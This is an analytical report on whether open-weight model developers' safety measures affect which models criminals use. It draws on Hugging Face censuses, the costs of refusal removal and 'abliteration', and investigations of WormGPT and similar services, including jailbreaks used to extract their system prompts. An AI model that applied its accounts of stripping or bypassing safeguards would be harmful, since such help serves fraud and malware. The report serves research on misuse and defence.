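# Do developers' safety choices change which open AI models criminals use?

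## How a released model ends up in criminal use

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The best-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the French company Mistral. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude stay on servers their developers control, and people can use them only through a website, an app or a programming interface.

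The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, suspend accounts and correct the model later. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls. Other people can then use and modify the model "without oversight and control by the initial developer" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The developer also can't see what people ask of a copy running on their own computers (WYSU, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). It therefore has to take any measures against misuse by the time it releases the model. Some developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, some filter the training data, and some write prohibitions into the licence. Whether these measures affect which models criminals end up using is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on who chooses the model.

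### What happens to a model before and after release

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it. The resulting pretrained checkpoint can continue a text fluently, but it hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse them. The developer then trains it further to do both, and the part that teaches it to decline harmful requests is called refusal training. In one common method, human evaluators rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. Developers can also use two other safeguards. Data filtering leaves harmful or sexual material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and tamper-resistant training is meant to keep the safeguards working after someone alters the weights.

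Many developers publish the pretrained checkpoint as well as the finished model. The checkpoint has not yet been trained to refuse requests, so a person who starts from it has no refusals to remove. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, for language models without working safeguards. The most downloaded one they identified was a plain Mistral checkpoint that had never had safeguards.

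Once a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model medical vocabulary, but they can also do it to undo refusal training. Refusal removal here means any change to the weights that stops a model from refusing. One kind, "abliteration", edits the weights directly, with no further training. A third technique, merging, blends the weights of several models into one. Every altered version is a derivative, and the released model it came from is its parent model. An uncensored derivative is one that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. A company that hosts a model can also screen requests and answers with filters separate from the weights, but a person running a private copy can do without them.

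Large models do not fit on ordinary computers, so people compress them, usually by storing each weight less precisely. Compressing an existing model and uploading the smaller copy is called repackaging. Lin and colleagues tested a sample of compressed uncensored derivatives and found that they answered harmful questions at about the same rate as the models they came from (68% against 72%), so repackaging does not restore the missing refusals. People can download the copies from model hubs such as Hugging Face, Civitai (best known for image models) and the registry of Ollama, a program for running models at home.

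### One model, followed down the chain

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) maps this trade from Hugging Face to finished applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One of its cases covers every step.

Mistral released Mistral-Small-24B, a model with 24 billion parameters. Venice.ai, which sells access to well over a hundred models, then commissioned someone to remove the model's refusals: the creator of Dolphin, a popular series of uncensored derivatives. Venice reports that the resulting model refuses 2.2% of the time. People with no evident tie to Venice made 73 more copies of it in formats suited to home computers. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that connect either to this derivative or to Venice's paid interface. Most of the kinds of project it lists are ordinary, such as chatbots, coding assistants and cybersecurity tools, but at least one project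 is a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

The figure of 77 combines projects that use the free copy with those that use the paid interface, and a project's presence on GitHub is poor evidence of how many people ran it. Still, the case shows how far removed the clone's builder was from Mistral. Mistral had no say in what happened after the release, and the builder did not need to know how to remove the model's refusals because someone else had already done it.

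In the Venice case, a company paid for the alteration, which is unusual. Modifiers more often work without being asked, and 61% of those 10a Labs identified had published only one uncensored derivative. Repackagers are mostly different people, and only 24% of modifiers also repackage models. Repackaging is also far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for about half of all the compressed copies. Some repackagers take requests, so the models available for ordinary computers depend partly on user demand.

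| Person in the chain | What this person chooses | Who bears the work of refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which safeguards to build in, and whether to publish the weights | Nobody yet |
| Modifier | Which parent model to alter | The modifier, once |
| Repackager | Which derivatives to compress and re-upload | Already done |
| Application builder | Which finished model to use as the backend, the model that the application runs on | Usually already done |
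| End user | Which application or service to use | Usually already done |

### Most offenders never pick a parent model

Lin and colleagues describe the same sequence from the criminals' side. A modifier makes and uploads an uncensored derivative, and someone building a service searches the hub for a suitable model and builds it into an application. The researchers examined 52 web applications that ran on models without safeguards. In 85% of the services they class as malicious, the advertised purpose of the underlying model closely matched that of the service. Builders of such services, then, choose from finished models to suit the task. But 45 of those 55 services offered role-play or stories labelled NSFW ("not safe for work"), which covers erotic, dark and self-harm themes, and only 10 offered hacking help or malicious code. The 85% figure is therefore much better evidence about the market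 for NSFW role-play and fiction than about fraud or hacking.

End users are even further removed from the original model. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings involving such models, and 62.5% of them promoted ready-made applications. In the rest, skilled members explained how to build a private equivalent, mostly by recommending models that someone else had already uploaded. One subscription service, priced from $19.99 a month, showed customers its backends under made-up names that hid their origin, so subscribers could not have taken the parent models' safety training into account. Some paid services use no open weights. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a chatbot sold to cybercriminals that resells access to a closed model.

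Some offenders remove models' safeguards themselves, and this is getting easier. A report by the US broadcaster NPR, carried by WYSU, describes a cybercrime forum user who wanted to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls and received a recommendation for a program that automates refusal removal. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that work once suited to a senior data scientist now takes an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400. How much this changes is a matter of judgement. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed. The 32 forum listings that Lin and colleagues gathered support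 his view, though the sample is small and predates the spread of the newest tools.

If he is right, a developer's safety choices mainly affect modifiers. Those choices affect most offenders indirectly, through what modifiers make and repackagers copy.

### Who else wants a model that does not refuse

Many people besides criminals use uncensored models. Refusal training is imperfect, and users complain that models turn down innocuous requests. This can affect a novelist writing a murder or a security tester probing her own employer's network. Safety researchers also use uncensored models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) starts with uncensored derivatives from three model families, so that any caution the models show afterwards must come from the training under study. Police may use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack, according to Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US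 counterterrorism research consortium. Some hobbyists object on principle to a handful of companies deciding what a model may say.

Two reviews of GitHub applications that use uncensored derivatives found different malicious shares. 10a Labs sorted 1,643 applications and classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve lawful or harmful ends. A language model did the sorting in a single pass, and no human checked the results. Lin and colleagues reviewed 229 applications by hand and judged most of them benign. They classed 14 (about 6%) as malicious, 11 for NSFW role-play and 3 for NSFW storytelling. One of the 14 was a chatbot that imitates Hitler. Neither share measures crime, because erotic fiction about adults is legal in many countries and a harmless-looking chatbot can help write a scam.

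Hugging Face has the same trouble deciding which models to prohibit. Its content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model's failure to refuse harmful requests does not prove that it was designed for those purposes. Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face had removed one derivative labelled for offensive hacking while others with similar descriptions stayed up.

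Image models are a partial exception to this ambiguity. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the person who altered the model intended. For text models, a count of uncensored derivatives combines demand from criminals with demand from everyone else.

### A rule for the choice

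It helps to have a crude rule for what a person gains from one model compared with another. The following is this report's own simplification and comes from no study:

value = usefulness for the task − removal cost − running cost − legal risk

Usefulness is what the model's help is worth to this person. Removal cost is the money and skill needed to remove the model's refusals, plus any loss of quality that results. Running cost covers hardware or a subscription. Legal risk is the chance of prosecution, a lawsuit or a takedown, weighted by how bad each would be. If all four are measured in dollars, the person picks the option with the highest value. Doing without AI is also an option, and its value is zero.

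In an example with invented numbers, Model A has strong refusal training and is worth $50 to an offender once the refusals are removed. Removing them costs $1,000. Model B is weaker but has no safeguards, and is worth $45. Running cost and legal risk are the same for both models, so they don't affect the choice between them.

An offender working alone would have to pay the whole $1,000 to remove A's safeguards and would get only $50 worth of help, so he would choose B. If one modifier pays the $1,000 and uploads the result, and 10,000 people use it, the cost is 10 cents each. A is then worth $49.90 to each user and B is still worth $45, so everyone chooses A. In practice the users pay nothing, since the modifier has usually done the work for reasons of his own. Sharing doesn't reduce B's $5 disadvantage for each user, which adds up to $50,000 across the group. A's safeguards would push these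 people towards B only if removing them cost more than $50,000. In general, the break-even cost of removal is the gap in usefulness per user multiplied by the number of people who share the modified model.

Real removal costs look similar to the invented one. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays that removing the refusals cost about $4,400 in computing, and that Anthropic estimated about $1,200 for a team that had done it before. Afterwards the model refused 2 to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Split among 10,000 users, the cost is 44 cents each, or 12 cents at the lower estimate. These figures leave out wages and know-how, and Anthropic competes with Zhipu. But altered copies were online within days of the release,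 so other people evidently found the job affordable.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model came out "without meaningful safeguards", although its original refusal rate was over 90%. They meant that the refusals were easy to bypass. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time.

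Many users can benefit from one person's work in removing a model's refusals, but if the removal damages the model, every copy carries the damage. Knowledge that data filtering kept out is also missing from every copy until someone trains the model on it. A safeguard that makes the modified model worse can therefore hinder offenders even when many of them share it, unlike one that only makes the modifier's job harder. Skill can also act as a threshold, because there is no modified model to share until someone manages the removal. Once that person uploads the result, the difficulty no longer matters to anyone else.

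Open weights let people run a model without a commercial provider (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026), but someone still has to supply the hardware. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which a lone offender would have to rent, whereas a paid service can spread the rent over its subscribers.

People choose less carefully than this rule describes, and many will use the first model they manage to install. The rule still shows where a developer's choices could affect which model they use.

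### Three possible answers

Safety choices might reduce total misuse if some offenders found no available model worth the trouble. In the example, this happens only if those offenders also find B and every similar model useless.

Safety choices might instead displace misuse, with offenders moving to another model, site or method when one becomes harder to use. Misuse of the hardened model would fall and misuse of something else would rise. The safety choices could still partly succeed, because an offender who moves from model A to model B loses $5 worth of help, and would lose more if model B were much worse.

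Or they might make no difference. Modifiers would strip whatever was popular and capable, hardened or not, and offenders would use the results.

The over-representation ratio can help tell these apart. It is a model's share of misuse-related versions or content divided by its share of ordinary ones. A family with 20% of ordinary derivatives and 40% of uncensored ones has a ratio of 2, so people uncensor it, and may misuse it, more than its popularity would predict. If safety choices made no difference, hardened and unhardened families should have similar ratios. Both deterrence and displacement should lower the ratios of hardened families, so distinguishing between them would require measuring the total amount of misuse.

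The ratio can mislead, though, because people have little to remove from a model that seldom refuses. Strict refusal training could therefore raise the number of uncensored derivatives without changing the amount of crime. Researchers need to consider records of what people upload to hubs alongside records of which models criminal services run on.

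## What model-hub records show

An over-representation ratio compares each model family's number of uncensored derivatives with how much ordinary use the family gets. Model hubs record both. Three studies have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face, and their results differ widely, partly because they define "uncensored" differently. Compared with figures for the whole market, the counts suggest that modifiers mostly alter whichever models are popular at the time. Some families depart from that pattern, but nobody has yet linked these exceptions to safety.

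### What a hub keeps on file

Each model on Hugging Face has a page, called a repository, with the weights, a description, tags, an upload date and a download count. The uploader can use a tag to declare the parent model, and researchers rely heavily on that tag to sort derivatives into families. Uploaders often omit information. 10a Labs could not establish the parent model's origin for 777 of the 12,360 repositories it counted. More than half of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found lacked the configuration file that shows a model's architecture.

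Download counts are harder to interpret. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 leading open language models. Software that fetches a model for every test it runs therefore raises the count each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face downloads from 2020 to 2025, gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests keep fetching one small, old model that hardly anyone uses. To limit this effect, the study uses an internal Hugging Face figure that counts at most one download per user per model per day. Its main analysis also excludes downloads of models more than a year old.

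Download counts can differ greatly from actual use, as some hypothetical cases show. A test server that fetches a model ten times a day adds 3,650 to the raw count in a year, while a criminal who fetches it once and sells access to 10,000 subscribers adds one. Someone who removes a model's refusals and doesn't share the result adds one download to the parent model and nothing to the count of uncensored derivatives. A novelist's download also looks the same as a fraudster's. Hub records can show which models people alter and share, but not how many of those people are criminals.

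Model-hub records are still the right place to start, because anyone who wants to build on an uncensored model will usually have to download it. Few services that run models for their users offer uncensored ones. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, in October 2025.

### The rise of Chinese parent models

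10a Labs has the most recent data. It searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 candidate repositories and rejected 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 date from January 2024 to early March 2026. They comprise 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets that GPT-5 classed as malicious.

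Western parent models account for 57% of these repositories and Chinese ones for 38%. Llama makes up 52% of the Western group, Google's Gemma 17% and Mistral 15%, while Qwen makes up 80% of the Chinese group. Llama and Qwen therefore each account for about 30% of all the repositories, Gemma for about 10% and Mistral for about 9%. These totals are approximate because 10a Labs calculated the shares within the Western group only from repositories whose parent it could identify.

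The share of new uncensored models built on Chinese models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since moved between 43% and 51%. It stayed in that range even when the automation of refusal removal in late 2025 nearly quadrupled the number of new uncensored models uploaded each month.

10a Labs thinks modifiers use Qwen because it is widely available, not because they prefer it. Its evidence is that the leading producers differ in whether they favor Chinese or Western models. The most prolific producer of Chinese-based derivatives takes 61% of its parent models from Chinese families, but two other leading producers take 83% and 69% of theirs from Western ones. This evidence is weak because it covers only three accounts, and it also shows that individual modifiers have clear preferences.

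One modifier's choices can strongly affect the counts. Other people made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of the 192 models from that first producer. If the copies have the same mix of parent models as the originals, about a quarter of all the repositories in the census that are based on Chinese models either come from that one account or copy its work. An apparent change in the community's preferences could therefore partly reflect which models one person happened to work on.

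As with the GitHub applications, no human checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong. Lin and colleagues provide a rough idea of the likely error rate. They assembled 2,436 models whose status they had established from the descriptions, half of them uncensored, and tested several ways of telling the two halves apart. Keyword matching classified 74% correctly, and Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that read the descriptions, classified 85% correctly. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, so 10a Labs probably did better, but an error rate of even a few per cent would mean hundreds of misclassified repositories.

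### Tracing models by their relatives

Lin and colleagues wanted a method that would work even when a model's description doesn't mention safeguards, so they looked to related models for evidence. If a model's maker created it by fine-tuning an uncensored parent model on a collection of harmful text, it is probably uncensored too.

The researchers represented these records as a graph, in which each point is a model or a training dataset and each line runs from a parent to something people made from it. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safeguarded, along with 171 datasets. They then trained a neural network to classify every point from its own description and those of its neighbours, giving more weight to the neighbours that proved informative. It correctly classified 98.9% of the labelled models held back from training. One of its mistakes was to class one of Meta's safeguarded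 Llama models as uncensored, apparently because the description warned about unpredictable output.

The method classed 11,598 of 17,104 models collected by July 2025 as uncensored, and about three-quarters of those were compressed copies. Lin and colleagues asked 84 of the uncensored models 55 harmful questions each and concluded that all 84 had been classed correctly. These models answered 69% of the questions on average, compared with 23% for 22 safeguarded models, so a model classed as uncensored may still refuse some questions.

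Most of the 17,104 models in the graph came from searching Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", so a model whose page contained none of those terms was unlikely to be included. The method improved the sorting of the models in this sample, but it could not find models that the search had missed.

The researchers could report model families only by architecture, and only for the 5,294 models with a configuration file. Llama was the most common, with 2,820 models (53%), followed by Mistral with 1,158 (22%) and Qwen2 with 553 (10%). Other developers can train their own models on Llama's architecture without using Meta's weights, so the Llama figure may include models that Meta's safety choices did not affect. The Qwen2 figure leaves out other generations of Qwen.

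### When a pretrained checkpoint counts as uncensored

Lin and colleagues count models that never had safeguards as uncensored, which has a large effect on their download ranking.

Five of the ten most downloaded models on the list are pretrained checkpoints: Mistral-7B and four older models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J series. Two more are versions that Mistral trained to follow instructions. Other people made the remaining three, for chat, role-play and coding, from checkpoints with no refusal training. None of the ten was made by removing refusals from a model.

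| What counts as uncensored | Most downloaded model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Any model without proper safeguards | Mistral-7B, the pretrained checkpoint | 20.0 million |
| The same, leaving out pretrained checkpoints | Mistral-7B-Instruct, Mistral's own instruction-following version | 12.0 million |
| Only models altered by someone other than the original developer | Zephyr-7B, a chat model made from the Mistral checkpoint | 6.9 million |
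| Only models from which someone removed refusals | None of the top ten | Under 2.6 million |

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. The top ten models account for 85 million of these, and the five pretrained checkpoints alone account for 50 million. Without the top ten, the average falls to about 8,100.

The broad definition, which includes checkpoints, suits a question about what an offender could use. But people also download checkpoints to build medical chatbots and translation tools, so 20 million downloads of Mistral-7B is poor evidence of demand for an uncensored model. The narrow definition is better for asking whether safety training affects which models people strip of safeguards. Under the broad definition, Mistral leads by downloads, but Llama leads by number of models.

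### A few accounts and most of the downloads

Sokhansanj used a narrower definition than Lin and colleagues and looked for signs that someone had altered a model to weaken its safeguards. He searched for 18 keywords and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. The keywords included "roleplay", which appears on many harmless models, so even this count probably includes some models whose safeguards nobody had weakened.

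Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of these models, though about a tenth of the models had no figure. The five pretrained checkpoints on Lin and colleagues' list together had more, at 50 million, and a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had nearly as many, at 38.4 million.

A few dozen people and small teams supply most of the uncensored models that people download. The top five accounts have 60.6% of the downloads, and the top twenty have 85.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the 60.6% figure for the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts, but the detailed results give it for the top five.) The top account has 18.5% of the repositories and 21.5% of the downloads.

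In the same paper, Sokhansanj treated any repository without a compression label as holding an uncompressed model, and found that compressed models had only 10.1% of downloads. But many compressed copies probably had no label, since the busiest account, which 10a Labs identifies as the largest repackager, had more than twice that share on its own.

Llama is the largest family, with 4,386 repositories, about half the total. The second generation of Qwen has 1,096 and the third has 429. But the trend was away from Llama. Qwen's share rose from 16.6% of the repositories created before March 2025 to 32.1% of those created afterwards, and Gemma's rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. Sokhansanj assigned families from names, tags and configuration files, which could inflate the figure for Llama because a model of any family may be tagged "llama.cpp", the name of a popular program for running compressed models.

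The journal *Future Internet* published Sokhansanj's two-page correction to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* on 14 January 2026. Drexel University's catalogue entry for the correction does not list the changes, so some of the October figures may no longer be correct.

### How popular each family is

None of the three censuses compares its shares by model family with those in the wider market, but Lambert and Brand's download counts make that comparison possible. The models they track had 2.04 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. Qwen accounted for 942 million (46%) and Llama for 476 million (23%). Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek had each passed 120 million, or about 6%, by January 2026. Chinese developers accounted for 56% of downloads, American developers for 36% and European developers for 8%.

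Lambert and Brand also count new derivatives, a closer measure of what modifiers do. They leave out repackaged copies and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell. Over roughly the last year of their data, Llama and Gemma each held about 10%.

Qwen leads on both measures, but the size of its lead in downloads is uncertain. *Economies of Open Intelligence* puts DeepSeek ahead, with 9.6% of downloads against 4.6% for Qwen, among models created in the year to August 2025. Lambert and Brand put Qwen far ahead of DeepSeek. Automated traffic probably explains part of the disagreement, since the limit of one download per user per day removes much of it. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that such traffic inflates the counts most for small models, where Qwen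 is strongest. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models from six rival developers combined. Repackaging may explain some of the rest. The leading name in *Economies of Open Intelligence* for the year to August 2025 is a group that repackages other developers' models, so some Qwen downloads may appear under other names.

On the hosting service OpenRouter, Llama handled 37.4% of the text that went through the leading open models in January 2025, but by August it had dropped out of the top ten. People who build new derivatives were slower to move away from Llama, so comparisons with a model's popularity depend somewhat on how popularity is measured.

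### Which families people uncensor more than expected

The table compares shares from 10a Labs and Sokhansanj with Lambert and Brand's figures for the nearest available dates, which match only roughly. The ratios are this report's own calculations. A ratio of 1 means that people uncensor a model family as often as expected from its popularity.

| Parent models | Share of uncensored repositories | Share of the whole market | Ratio |
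|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese | 43–51% of new uploads, mid-2025 to early 2026 (10a Labs) | 70% of new derivatives, February 2026 | 0.6–0.7 |
| All Western | 49–57%, same period (10a Labs) | 30%, same month | 1.6–1.9 |
| Qwen | 32% of uploads, March to September 2025 (Sokhansanj) | 40% or more of new derivatives, from May 2025 | 0.8 or less |
| Gemma | 12%, same period (Sokhansanj) | About 10%, same period | About 1.2 |
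| Llama | About 30% of all uploads, 2024 to early 2026 (10a Labs) | 23% of downloads, late 2023 to early 2026 | 1.3 |
| Qwen | About 30%, same period (10a Labs) | 46%, same period | 0.7 |
| Mistral | About 9%, same period (10a Labs) | 6–8%, same period | 1.1–1.4 |

Popularity explains most of the change. Chinese models' share of uncensored uploads rose from 1% to about half in little more than a year, while Qwen went from a negligible share of all new derivatives to a clear lead. Ratios between 0.6 and 1.9 are modest by comparison. These figures are better evidence for 10a Labs' reading than the habits of three accounts.

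Still, the ratio is below 1 for Chinese models and above 1 for Western ones every time. Several features of the data could produce this gap even if developers' safety choices had no effect. Two-thirds of the repositories in 10a Labs' census are compressed copies, which Lambert and Brand leave out. If repackagers make more copies of each Western derivative than of each Chinese one, the Western ratio will be too high. The 70% also comes from a single month, when the Chinese share was near its peak. In the second quarter of 2025, when 55% of uncensored uploads were built on Chinese models, the Chinese ratio may have been close to 1 or above it.

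Timing raises Llama's download-based ratio and lowers Qwen's. 10a Labs counts an uncensored Llama from 2024 the same as one from 2026 in its total, but about five-sixths of all the downloads came in the final twelve months, when Qwen was in the lead.

Comparing Llama and Qwen when their downloads were nearly equal avoids this problem. In September 2025, the month in which Sokhansanj finished collecting his data, each had about 325 million downloads. Sokhansanj had counted 4,386 uncensored Llama repositories and 1,525 from the two main generations of Qwen, so people had uploaded nearly three times as many uncensored versions of Llama for the same number of downloads. Lin and colleagues' count by architecture, from two months earlier, gives a ratio of about five to one. In 10a Labs' data for March 2026, the two families have about the same number of uncensored versions, but Qwen had twice as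 many downloads by then, so Llama had about twice as many uncensored versions per download. Llama is over-represented relative to Qwen in all three counts.

Much of this may come from Qwen's tiny models, which attract automated downloads but are of little interest to people who modify models. Sokhansanj found that uncensored models cluster at around 8 billion parameters. Lambert and Brand's list of the ten most downloaded models of about that size, as of May 2026, includes four Llamas with 268 million downloads in total and four Qwens with 292 million. Dividing 10a Labs' equal shares for the two families by these downloads gives Llama a ratio only about 9% higher than Qwen's. This fairer baseline removes nearly all of the gap in the newest census. It would not remove the gap in Sokhansanj's, although the llama.cpp tags might account for some of that.

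### Do the ratios follow safety?

No study appears to have tested whether models with better safety scores have lower ratios. A proper test would need to measure how often each parent model refuses harmful requests, how hard its safety training is to remove, and how many uncensored derivatives it has. It would also have to account for size, release date and licence, any of which could matter more than safety. The three censuses group their results by model family, and a family such as Llama spans several generations with different safety training.

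Sokhansanj comes closest to having both kinds of data. He tested five unaltered models on 50 unsafe requests, and the two Qwen models complied with even fewer than the one Llama model. Qwen also has the lower ratio, as expected if strict refusals deter people from modifying a model. But the comparison covers only three models from two families and doesn't account for how hard refusals are to remove. The altered Qwen models he tested also consistently complied, so the original models' strictness had not stopped people from removing their refusals.

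Sokhansanj suggests that safety training protected one family, Microsoft's Phi series of small models. Phi's share of uncensored repositories fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. He thinks modifiers may have found that refusal removal works less well on Phi, perhaps because its training for reasoning embeds the safeguards more deeply. If he is right, this would be the first sign in hub data of a developer's choices deterring modifiers. However, none of the 20 altered models he tested was a Phi, so he has no direct evidence for this explanation. Phi's share may also have fallen because the family was losing users. It is not among the ten most downloaded models in any of the size classes that Lambert and Brand list, and they don't give its share of ordinary derivatives to compare with its share of uncensored repositories.

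## What criminal services have run on

Services advertised on hacking forums are better evidence of what offenders use than hub records are, provided someone can identify the model each service runs on. That is often hard because sellers hide which model they use or lie about it. Among the services investigators have traced since 2023, closed models outnumber open-weight ones by about two to one. Nobody has shown that any of these sellers altered a model's weights.

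### The first WormGPT

In March 2023 a Portuguese programmer, Rafael Morais, announced a chatbot called WormGPT on Hack Forums, a large forum where people trade cybercrime tools. It went on sale in June. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) gives the usual price as €60 to €100 a month, with a private installation for about €5,000. Customers bought it for help with malware and scam emails. Morais told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 people had paid.

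Morais also said the service had run on GPT-J from the start. EleutherAI, a group of open-source AI researchers, released that 6-billion-parameter model in 2021 without refusal training, so Morais had no refusals to remove. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that he claimed to have fine-tuned it on malware-related data.

Everything known about WormGPT's backend comes from the man who sold the service, and he declined to tell Krebs where his models came from. He called his large data set the "game changer", but said in the same interview that WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI".

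The use of GPT-J is poor evidence that criminals avoid models with refusal training. When Morais began work in February 2023, few open models had such training. Meta released Llama 2, whose chat version did, five months later.

Krebs published Morais's name on 8 August 2023, and WormGPT shut down the same day. By then Morais had started blocking requests about ransomware and financial crime, so WormGPT had more restrictions than the model it ran on.

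### The market in 2023

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) surveyed the services that followed in *Malla*, short for malicious applications of language models. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, up to October 2023, and found 25 that advertised a total of 14 services. They also found 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can make a chatbot by writing instructions for an existing model. Across the 212 services and chatbots, they identified eight underlying models, six of them closed.

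The team obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. It also paid for three others, including WormGPT and a rival called FraudGPT, but got no access. WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses nevertheless took in $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, a period that ended more than a month after the announced shutdown. Cisco Talos, another security research team, later tried to buy FraudGPT and received a login that did not work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for software to get past the login page. Talos concluded that he had no working product.

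Two of the nine services that the researchers obtained, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, consisted of jailbreak prompts, which get a model to ignore its refusal training without changing its weights. The researchers traced the backends of the other seven by reading the source code of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, checking XXXGPT's page on Poe, and watching the network traffic of the services that ran on websites.

Three cases remained uncertain after that, so Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a model from its answers, using 15,114 answers from six candidate models. Its precision and recall both reached 87%. The classifier always picks one of its candidates, even when the true model is not among them, but its results in these three cases matched what the services' own pages or traffic had already suggested, which makes them more believable.

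Six of the seven services ran on OpenAI's closed models. BadGPT, XXXGPT and EscapeGPT used GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT used two older models from the Davinci series, which the researchers class as uncensored although OpenAI did not release their weights. The sellers of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT did not need a jailbreak. Only FreedomGPT ran on an open model, a ready-made uncensored derivative of Llama 2.

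OpenAI withdrew the Davinci models in January 2024, and all three services that depended on them stopped working.

The 198 chatbots relied even more on closed models. Of these, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, 16 on versions of Claude and six on GPT-4. Only two used an open-weight model, Pygmalion-13B, a role-play model that others had made from Meta's first Llama. But the chatbots' makers could choose only from the models that Poe and FlowGPT offered, so the figures reflect that limited choice at least as much as criminals' preferences. The figures are also three years old, and open models have improved a great deal since.

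### Two more WormGPTs

After the original WormGPT service ended, others advertised new versions under the same name. On 26 October 2024, someone calling himself xzin0vich advertised one on BreachForums, another hacking forum, and his Telegram channel reached about 7,500 members. A second seller, keanu, advertised his own version on 25 February 2025. Simonovich, who works for the security company Cato Networks, got access to both and found that they wrote phishing emails and password-stealing scripts on request.

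Simonovich used jailbreaks to find out which models the criminals' chatbots ran on. Both chatbots used a system prompt, a block of hidden instructions that the operator adds to every conversation. Replies from keanu's chatbot identified its model as Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and then revealed its instructions. A few days later, the instructions had changed and included an order not to reveal them. Simonovich concluded that keanu was paying for access to Grok and using the system prompt to get round its refusals.

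Xzin0vich's instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and told the chatbot not to answer as the standard version would. The chatbot also gave two details of its architecture that match Mixtral's. Simonovich has "high confidence" that the chatbot ran on Mixtral. The instructions are good evidence, because the operator wrote them for his own use and tried to keep them secret. The architectural details are weaker evidence, because they are public and a different model could repeat them.

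Simonovich thinks xzin0vich probably also fine-tuned Mixtral on illicit data, but he reports no test of this. The system prompt alone could explain the behaviour he saw. One way to check would be to give an ordinary copy of Mixtral the same system prompt and compare the answers.

In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Simonovich says that xAI could in theory identify these instructions and cut off the accounts, but he expects sellers to keep coming back. Mistral could not do this to someone who hosts Mixtral himself, although Simonovich did not establish whether xzin0vich hosted it or rented access from a hosting company.

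### Searching for the models by name

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues started with a list of uncensored open models from Hugging Face and looked for places where criminals mentioned or used them. They collected 16,106 listings from Hack Forums, BreachForums and XSS.is. Only 32 (0.2%) concerned these models, and those listings named 61 models in all.

That is a small number, but the method could find only listings that named a model. It would miss sellers who claimed to have built their own, as many do. Two of the listings, for WormGPT and a service called NanoGPT, named GPT-J as the backend. In another, a forum member explained how to build a private "DarkGPT" from ready-made uncensored derivatives. The DarkGPT in the earlier study had run on a closed OpenAI model, so services with the same name can run on different models.

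The researchers had more success with web applications. They began with 853 that directories listed as uncensored and narrowed these to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They identified backends for 65 of the 188, and 52 of those used at least one uncensored open model. They found the backend through network traffic for 30 of the 52, and through settings pages or users' discussions for the other 22.

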